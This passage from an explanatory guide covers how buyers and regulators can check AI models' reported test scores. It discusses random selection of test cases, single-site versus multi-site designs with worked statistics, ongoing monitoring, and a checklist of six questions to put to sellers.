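Cryptography can also help show that the test cases were drawn at random. Suppose a company commits to a list of all its cases from last year, and a public lottery held afterwards selects the test cases. Anyone can then check that the company didn't pick them. This would have stopped the imaginary lender from hand-picking its records. But the lender could still have left awkward records off the list before committing to it. No calculation on the list can reveal that, so somebody has to compare the list with the lender's actual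 business.

### When one evaluation is enough

The best argument for relying on a single evaluation is that a good one can satisfy all six premises. Suppose a hospital draws 1,700 random scans from its own recent patients, keeps them from the developer, has experts label them, and runs the exact product it would buy on them once. The test is large, the cases are as independent as the hospital needs, and nobody chose them for their answers. The result supports a decision about that hospital as long as its patients and equipment stay much the same, and a second test set from somewhere else would add little.

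Labelling is expensive, too. If an expert needs ten minutes per scan, labelling 1,700 scans takes about 283 hours, and labelling that many at each of five hospitals takes more than 1,400. The International Network treats cost as a principle of test design, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A shared test also lets buyers compare models. If every seller used a different test set, a buyer couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test. NIST's AITE programme combines a common test with hidden data for this reason.

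Most scores that reach a verifier, though, come from a public benchmark or the developer's own data rather than from such a test, and adding more cases of the same kind can't make up for that. A regulator also has to decide for many sites at once, which is difficult because results can vary widely between hospitals, as they did for the Epic sepsis model.

Testing at several sites also adds less cost than it may seem to, since the regulator can spread the same number of labels over them. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 90 percent and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 1,700 scans from one randomly chosen hospital, the estimate of the average has a standard error of 5.1 points. With 170 scans from each of ten hospitals, the standard error is 1.7 points. The ten-hospital design also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy varies between hospitals. The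 extra cost, which may be considerable, comes from contracts, data access and staff time at ten hospitals rather than from labelling.

A buyer with one site can use a published score to shortlist a model, then test it on a random sample of her own cases. Even a small sample can show that the published score is badly wrong for her site. If a model advertised as 98 percent accurate gets 150 of 200 local cases right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy is about 69 to 80 percent, which is enough to reject the advertised score for her cases.

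Neither approach covers what happens later, so the buyer also needs to monitor the model. She could label 200 random cases every month and investigate if 32 or more are wrong. If the model stays 90 percent accurate, this gives a false alarm in about 0.5 percent of months. A fall to 80 percent would trigger the alarm in the first month more than 90 percent of the time, but a fall to 87 percent would do so only about 13 percent of the time. She should therefore also combine results across months to look for a slow decline. She needs to test the model again whenever it is updated. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), deals with changes to AI devices that a manufacturer plans in advance.

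### Questions to ask about a reported score

A verifier can put one question to the seller or evaluator for each premise.

1. How many cases were there, and how many did the model get right? With both numbers she can compute the interval herself and see whether its lower limit meets her requirement. A percentage alone doesn't allow this.
2. How many separate sources did the cases come from? She should ask about templates, documents, patients and sites, and whether the interval allows for them.
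3. How did a case get into the test set, and which cases had no chance of getting in? "We used all the cases with a confirmed diagnosis" sounds thorough, but it may leave out most of the people whom the model cleared.
4. Where and when did the cases arise, and how do they differ from mine? If the seller has results by site, period or group, the most relevant ones are for conditions like her own, even if the average is more flattering.
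5. Who had seen these cases or their scores before, and what other tests did anyone run? The answer should include unpublished tests, earlier versions of the model and the number of attempts.
6. Is the product on offer the same model, with the same settings and surrounding software, and who decided which answers were right? If an AI judge marked the answers, she should ask how often people agreed with it on a random sample.
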